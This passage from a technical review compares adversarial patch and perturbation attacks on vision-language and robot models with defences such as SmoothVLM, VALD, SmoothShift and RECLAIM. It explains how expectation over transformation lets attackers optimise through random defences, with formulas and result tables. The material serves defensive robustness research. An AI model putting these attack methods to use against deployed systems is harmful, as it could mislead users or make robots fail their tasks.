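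Let f be the model, x the attacked image and t a random change that the defence draws from a distribution T. The attacker optimises the average of f(t(x)) over T, using the fact that

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))].

The left side is the direction in which to change the image to shift the average output. The right side is an average that the attacker can estimate by sampling random changes. The error of the estimate shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so randomness makes the attack take more computation but doesn't hide the direction. The method is still common. Pang and colleagues, for example, averaged over random positions when making their patches for robot models.

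A small calculation shows why averaging favours patches that survive masking. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one number in a token is a sum over 196 pixels, and that the attacker wants this sum to be 98. If pixel i contributes cᵢ and the defence masks each pixel with probability p, the average squared error is

((1 − p)Σcᵢ − 98)² + p(1 − p)Σcᵢ².

The first term penalises a wrong average, and the second penalises large contributions, even if they cancel out. With p = 10%, the error is about 100 for a pattern in which every pixel contributes 0.5, but about 2,045 for one in which half the pixels contribute +11 and the other half −10. EOT favours the first pattern and can reduce its error to about 5 by raising each contribution to 0.555.

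This covers only one sum, but a real patch has to control many such sums through many layers. There may be no pattern that both survives masking and produces the attacker's text. If such a pattern exists, EOT can defeat a random defence completely. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes EOT as reducing accuracy under attack to 0% for a network that relies on random transformations.

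### Defences that looked strong at first

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 contest in which independent teams submitted attacks and defences for image classifiers. A defence based on random resizing and padding came second out of 107. According to *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020), this defence rescales the image, pads it and then returns it to a fixed size, losing some pixels.

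Random resizing and padding classified 92.4% of the attacked images correctly on average, but only 25.2% under the attack that worked best against it. The attackers changed every pixel slightly and could neither inspect nor query the defences. The winning defence had an even larger gap, with 95.3% on average and 11.8% in the worst case. The highest worst-case score, 53.6%, came from the team in 24th place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* later broke random resizing and padding with expectation over transformation (EOT).

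Two early patch defences failed in a similar way, although neither was random. Digital watermarking detects dense regions of pixels that influence the output unusually strongly. Local gradients smoothing detects regions where colours change sharply, as they often do inside a patch, and suppresses them. Chiang and colleagues broke both by including the defence's processing step when optimising the patch. Local gradients smoothing was the uncertified defence whose accuracy fell to 14%. Xiang and colleagues write that such failures inspired many of the certified defences.

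More recently, *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested a vision-language model for infrared images that had been trained to resist a particular patch. That patch succeeded in only 15.33% of cases, but a patch optimised again for the retrained model succeeded in 78.00%.

The failures of these defences show that a defence's results against unadapted attacks are a poor guide to its results against attacks adapted to it. They don't prove that SmoothVLM would fail, because none of these defences masks random pixels and takes a vote.

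### SmoothVLM's own EOT test

Sun and colleagues tested an attacker who knows that the defence masks random pixels. This attacker looks for the patch P that minimises

E[ℓ(VLM(I ⊕ t(P)), Y)], averaged over random masks t.

Here, I is the image, ⊕ pastes the masked patch onto it, Y is the text the attacker wants, and ℓ measures how far the model is from producing that text. For the attack that imitates another picture, ℓ is the distance between the two sets of image vectors. This distance must fall below 0.4 for the attack to succeed.

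The optimisation ran for 8,000 steps, and the loss stayed above 0.4 when it included masking. Sun and colleagues describe the resulting attack success rates as extremely low. They conclude that patches made with EOT are very hard to optimise and are also sensitive to masking.

The test is useful because many papers on defences don't include an adaptive attack. But it shows only that one optimiser failed within one budget. The loss never reached the required level, so the attack failed before the vote had any effect. A different objective or a longer search might succeed.

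The computing budget also looks small. Sun and colleagues argue that the attack would need at least ten times as much computation with EOT, making it intractable. Ten times the 30 minutes of an ordinary attack would be about five hours on one graphics processor, which is feasible for many attackers. The researchers don't report how many masks each step averaged over, but their run time of about 50 minutes for the 8,000 steps suggests few, unless the processor handled many in parallel.

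The attacker in the test also prepares for a slightly different defence, because the formula masks only the patch while SmoothVLM masks the whole image. The attacker therefore optimises the patch in intact surroundings, but in use the surroundings also have missing pixels. Masking the surroundings could make the attack harder by adding variation, or easier by hiding some of the real content. An attack would have to average over masks on the whole image to match the defence.

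An adaptive patch only has to work on somewhat more than half of the masked copies, because the defence decides by vote. Suppose the defence uses ten copies and the attacker needs at least six matching answers. If the patch works on 5% of masked copies, the attacker almost never wins the vote. If it works on 50%, the attacker wins 38% of the time, and at 70% the figure is 85%. (These figures come from the binomial formula and treat the copies as independent.) The vote therefore reduces the success rate of weak attacks but increases that of strong ones.

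### Whether text is a harder target

Sun and colleagues respond to such doubts mainly by arguing that a sequence of words is harder to control than a single class label. If that is why EOT failed, its successes against classifiers may be weak evidence about vision-language models.

The argument is plausible for attackers who need a long, specific text, but many don't. A robot model may choose from a short list of commands, and an attacker who wants a chatbot to be unhelpful only needs it to reply "I do not know". An attacker who wants any wrong description doesn't need a particular text. Their loss curves don't test the argument, because the attack that imitates a picture optimises image vectors, not words. The threshold of 0.4 applies to that objective, and other objectives might not need such a close match.

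SmoothLLM, the text defence on which SmoothVLM builds, offers some evidence that random changes are hard to plan for. Robey and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks against it. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025), a survey, reports that the defence showed some resistance to both. This evidence has the same weakness as the EOT test, since the people who proposed the defence also built the attacks.

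The survey also reports results for PAIR, an attack that uses persuasive, ordinary language rather than a string of odd characters. SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by a factor of 2 on GPT-4 and on Vicuna, an open model. A sentence usually keeps its meaning when a few letters change, so it resembles the pixel pattern in which each pixel contributes little. The fragility that Robey and colleagues found therefore depends partly on the kind of attack, and other kinds may not share it.

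### VALD's comparison on three models

In February 2026, Kadvil and colleagues compared SmoothVLM with their own defence, VALD, on 1,000 photographs. They also measured SmoothVLM's effect on clean images, which Sun and colleagues had not reported separately. Kadvil and colleagues' version of SmoothVLM needs no target text. The judge sorts the captions for ten masked copies by whether they match the caption for the unmasked image, and the defence returns a random caption from the larger group.

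The scores in the table measure how similar a caption is in meaning to captions written by people, not the percentage of captions that are correct. Higher scores are better. MF-ii and MixAttack use the parameters of the model's image encoder, while M-Attack works without access to the target model.

| Model | Images | No defence | SmoothVLM | VALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | clean | 0.722 | 0.713 | 0.723 |
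| | MF-ii | 0.268 | 0.679 | 0.716 |
| | MixAttack | 0.440 | 0.653 | 0.701 |
| | M-Attack | 0.360 | 0.667 | 0.673 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | clean | 0.703 | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| | MF-ii | 0.217 | 0.663 | 0.706 |
| | MixAttack | 0.305 | 0.651 | 0.709 |
| | M-Attack | 0.261 | 0.622 | 0.655 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | clean | 0.723 | 0.702 | 0.723 |
| | MF-ii | 0.534 | 0.667 | 0.711 |
| | MixAttack | 0.565 | 0.660 | 0.704 |
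| | M-Attack | 0.484 | 0.668 | 0.689 |

SmoothVLM lowered the clean score by 0.009 on LLaVA and by slightly more than 0.02 on the other two models. Under attack, it recovered 60% to 92% of the score that the undefended model had lost. Recovery was highest against MF-ii on MiniGPT-v2 and lowest against MixAttack on Qwen3-VL, which the attacks had harmed much less when it was undefended.

All three attacks make small changes across the whole image instead of adding a patch. In these tests, they changed each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255. SmoothVLM recovered less when these whole-image changes were stronger. Its score on LLaVA fell from 0.683 to 0.616 when the limit for MixAttack rose from 8 to 24 steps.

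Sun and colleagues warned that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to adaptive whole-image attacks. The results here are compatible with that warning, because none of the three attacks was optimised to survive pixel masking.

SmoothVLM took 52.7 seconds per image on an RTX 6000 Ada graphics processor, 29 times as long as the 1.8 seconds for an ordinary caption. VALD took 1.9 seconds for images that passed its first check and 22.9 seconds for those that went through every stage. VALD took about 18 seconds to produce all the captions, so the judge probably accounted for most of SmoothVLM's time.

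### An attack that includes the defence's transformation

M-Attack uses cropping in its optimisation, so it partly tests what happens when an attacker plans for a defence. Kadvil and colleagues ran VALD with one type of transformation at a time to see how much each helped on LLaVA.

| Attack | No defence | VALD, cropping only | VALD, masking only | VALD, blurring only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF-ii | 0.268 | 0.716 | 0.694 | 0.718 |
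| MixAttack | 0.440 | 0.697 | 0.672 | 0.716 |
| M-Attack | 0.360 | 0.359 | 0.687 | 0.707 |

Cropping worked slightly better than masking against the two attacks that don't use cropping. Against M-Attack, which does, cropping gave no protection, with a score of 0.359 compared with 0.360 for the undefended model. Masking still worked, with a score of 0.687.

M-Attack was designed to withstand crops but not masks, so the experiment mainly shows that a transformation can lose its whole effect when the attack includes it. It doesn't show that masking is inherently safer than cropping. Masking would also lose its effect if an attacker could find a pattern that survives it, and Sun and colleagues tried to test whether this is possible.

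VALD's design may also explain part of the failure. An attacked image whose vectors stay similar under cropping passes VALD's first check and gets no further protection. SmoothVLM has no such check, so the 0.359 is not a reliable guide to how SmoothVLM would do with crops. Kadvil and colleagues use a mixture of transformations so that the defence doesn't depend on the attacker overlooking one particular change. The mixture scored 0.673 against M-Attack, a little below masking alone.

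In VALD, masking 10% of the pixels worked about as well as masking 20%, whereas heavier masking improved recovery in SmoothVLM's patch experiments. Weakening a patch may take more masking because its influence is concentrated in a small area, but the two papers also use different pipelines and scores.

### Attacks on a few regions of the image

*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents HardPatch, an attack on vision-language models that needs only the model's text output. It divides the image into 49 squares and alters up to four of them, about 8% of the area, starting with those that most affect the model's answer. In most experiments, each colour value changes by at most 16 out of 255, so the patches are much fainter than ordinary stickers.

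The table shows how closely the model's answers on ImageNet pictures matched the attacker's text, "Unknown", averaged over three tasks. The first row gives the similarity for unattacked images as a baseline, because even an unrelated answer doesn't score zero.

| Condition | BLIP-2 | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.450 | 0.457 | 0.447 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.835 | 0.859 | 0.831 |
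| Attack, colour distortion | 0.777 | 0.794 | 0.770 |
| Attack, JPEG compression | 0.762 | 0.748 | 0.756 |
| Attack, simple smoothing | 0.748 | 0.756 | 0.772 |
| Attack, patch diffusion | 0.725 | 0.713 | 0.709 |

Even the most effective defence, patch diffusion, removed only about a third of the attack's effect. Random rotation also helped little in a separate test on everyday photographs, lowering the score for LLaVA's captions from 0.841 to 0.784. Ai and colleagues therefore describe the attack as robust. But they count an attack as successful only if the similarity is above 0.8, and every average in the table with a defence applied is below that. The averages don't show how many individual attacks still succeeded.

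HardPatch weakens the idea that any small disturbance stops a local attack on a vision-language model. It gives no direct evidence about SmoothVLM, because Ai and colleagues didn't test random pixel masking or a vote over several copies. A control experiment suggests that covering the altered squares completely would work, though a defender would first have to find them. When the researchers blackened these squares instead of adding the adversarial pattern, the answers' similarity to the originals was still 0.91 to 0.93.

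### Random smoothing and shifting under EOT

*SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) reports the most informative recent test of a random defence under EOT. The defence blurs an image slightly and then shifts, rotates or rescales it, choosing the operations and their strength at random. It needs only one run of the vision-language model but, like SmoothVLM, has no certificate.

Chen and colleagues first looked at why whole-image attacks are fragile. In their example, shifting an attacked image by 3 pixels restored the correct answer, but shifting it by 14 pixels, the width of one of the squares LLaVA divides images into, did not. A 14-pixel shift moves each pattern to a neighbouring square without changing its position inside the square. On all three models they tested, shifts of one and two square widths protected less well than nearby distances. This fits the idea that attacks depend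 on a precise match between pixel values and the weights the encoder applies to them. Random masking also disturbs that match.

On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, LLaVA's accuracy was 48.6% on clean images and 10.9% under an attack that changed each colour value by up to 4 steps. SmoothShift raised accuracy under attack to 42.4% and lowered clean accuracy to 45.8%. The attacker in these tests ignored the defence.

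Chen and colleagues then let the attacker optimise through the defence with EOT, using new random settings at each step. This partly defeated SmoothShift, and averaging over more settings generally lowered accuracy further. Accuracy still stayed above that of the undefended model.

Unlike Sun and colleagues' test, the experiment varies the number of random draws. It shows that a low success rate with few draws can be misleading, but also that EOT doesn't always remove all of a random defence's benefit. SmoothShift combines randomness with blurring, which may remove part of an attack even when the attacker expects it.

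The results don't apply directly to patches. Chen and colleagues tested only whole-image attacks and did not test random masking. The defence also weakened as attackers were allowed larger changes, and a patch attacker can change pixels by up to 255 steps. On COCO, a captioning dataset, the defence's score against unadapted attacks fell from 101.9 with changes of up to 4 steps to 61.9 with changes of up to 32.

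### Patches in a robot's camera view

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests a patch defence on OpenVLA, the robot model that Pang and colleagues also attacked. The defence edits suspicious areas of the image rather than masking random pixels. It looks for areas that attract an unusual amount of the model's attention, discounts the robot's arm and gripper, and tries several edits, such as greying the areas out or filling them in from their surroundings. It keeps an edit if the model's attention and predicted actions meet its criteria, and otherwise leaves the image unchanged.

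In simulation, a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, reduced the share of completed tasks from 68.75% to zero. The RECLAIM defence raised that share to 52.9%. It hardly changed overall success on clean images, but on the longest tasks it lowered success from 50% to 30%. On NORA, a second robot model, it raised success under attack only from 37.1% to 40.1%.

In one control, Zhu and colleagues randomly rearranged the patch's pixels, which kept its colours but destroyed the pattern. The undefended robot then completed 69.6% of its tasks, about as many as without a patch. The attack therefore depended on how the pixels were arranged, which is consistent with masking being able to disrupt it. But the rearrangement moved nearly every pixel, while SmoothVLM masks at most 20%, so the control doesn't show how much random masking would be enough.

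The random-noise patch that Pang and colleagues tested on OpenVLA did much more harm than this rearranged one. This may be because Zhu and colleagues placed their patches in the background, whereas random placement can also cover objects the robot needs to see.

RECLAIM is also far faster than SmoothVLM because it runs its full search only once every 20 steps. It took an average of 0.55 seconds per control step, compared with 0.27 seconds without a defence. With the same settings, RECLAIM raised task success to between 38.3% and 54.6% against four kinds of patch. Zhu and colleagues did not report an attack designed to avoid attracting the model's attention, so RECLAIM's resistance to adaptive patches is also unknown.
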